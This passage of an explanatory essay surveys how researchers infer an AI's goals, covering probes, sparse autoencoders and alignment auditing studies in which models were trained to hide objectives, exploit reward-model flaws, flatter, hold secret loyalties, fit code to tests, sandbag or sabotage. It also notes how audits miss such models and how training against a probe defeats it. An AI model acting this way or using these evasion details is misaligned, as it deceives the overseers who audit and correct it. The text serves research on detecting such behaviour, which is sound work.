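An approximately correct assumption about how an agent plans is not always enough to infer its reward correctly either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far an agent can depart from several standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes wrong. It also cites earlier experiments in which a wrong assumption led to large errors.

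Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about behavior alone, and activations provide additional evidence, but a similar ambiguity affects probes. If the activation along a direction is high near a coin, the rest of the network might choose actions that raise it or actions that lower it. Steering the activations along that direction can show which, so steering experiments matter even more for claims about goals than for claims about forecasts.

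### Labels for an unknown goal

A probe needs labeled examples. A developer who suspects that an agent wants to reach the end of the row can label each square by its distance from the end, move the coin, and test the idea. But nobody can write labels for a goal they haven't thought of. Using the training reward as the label doesn't solve this, because an unintended goal survives training precisely when it earns about the same reward as the intended one.

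Fitting utilities to a model's choices doesn't require naming the goal in advance, but it reveals only preferences among the options offered, and only those of the persona answering. If a model secretly favors one country's interests, its choices among 10,000 mathematics, fiction and coding tasks might never show it.

Methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, leave the problem to whoever interprets the results. They can also find the wrong thing, as happened in the search for value in Pong. It is much easier to choose between candidate goals, as a person did in the *CoinRun* follow-up, than to think of the right one, but this only works if the right one is among the candidates.

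### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditing researchers have a more practical answer to the label problem: investigators can form hypotheses as they go. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit flaws it had not been trained to exploit. They also trained it to conceal its objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

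*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model, and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model. The comparison doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI investigators, which can be restarted as often as needed. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, the investigator used interpretability to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic had also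 used this game to develop the investigators, so the success rates may be too high.

In these audits, the investigators found clues about unusual topics in the activations, but nobody read the objective from a value signal. They had to guess what the clues meant and check the guess against behavior.

*AuditBench*, the main successor, tests whether such clues help across a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or writing programs that work only on the test cases. They taught half the models their behavior through documents describing it and half through example conversations, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses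 per attempt, which is generous.

An investigator that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations, by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. When the training against confessing was stronger, success fell by about 4 points in both groups.

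The averages combine results that differed widely between behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The chat-only investigator identified this in one of 16 runs, and the number rose to eight when a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about regulation. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and no activation tool helped to find that. For the model that wrote its programs to fit the test cases, the autoencoder found relevant features, which represented the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator didn't recognize what they indicated. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

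Chatting with a model is not always enough, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which investigators limited to a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Implanted behaviors may also differ from goals that develop in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, which could make their models unusually easy to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary a lot with how researchers implanted the behavior, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

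An implanted behavior may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently from the smaller Qwen set, before testing its own auditing method. Only seven showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen model. The method worked on all seven. An auditing tool that found nothing in the other six would not necessarily be faulty.

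### Uses that survive these limits

A value readout works best for testing a specific suspicion. If developers suspect that a coding model assigns more value to passing tests than to writing working programs, they can compare its readings for a program that passes the tests but doesn't work and one that works but fails the tests. The readings may differ even when the model's next action is the same. Developers can also take the readings without letting the model act, which is useful when the action is dangerous. The result is stronger evidence if they have already shown that changing the activations behind the reading changes the model's choices.

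Developers can compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, without a complete account of the model's goals. Suppose a probe reads 0.4 higher for repairing a program than for editing its tests at an early checkpoint, and 0.1 lower at a later one. Something relevant has probably changed, and developers can look for the cause. The gap between the two options is more informative than either option's value alone, because all the values can shift together without any change in behavior. Developers also need control comparisons on unrelated choices, since training can change how a model represents value so that an old probe no longer matches it. Training a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative, so developers should keep any probe they rely on for these comparisons out of training.

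A readout can also help people decide which cases to examine. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows why the highest readings deserve more attention than the average. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor scored thousands of test conversations for bad behavior. Its summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because many conversations with all five models contained minor misbehavior. A person who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor scored text rather than activations, but averaging value readings could hide a few important cases in the same way.

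Even a weak probe can help a reviewer find conversations that reveal an unintended goal. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations reveal one, and the reviewer has time to read 100. A random sample of 100 would include any of the 50 less than half the time. If ten of the 50 are among the probe's 100 highest readings, the reviewer will see those ten by reading the top 100. The other 40 would remain unread, and if the probe responds to the wrong thing, all 50 might. Finding nothing in the top 100 is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the model has no such goal.
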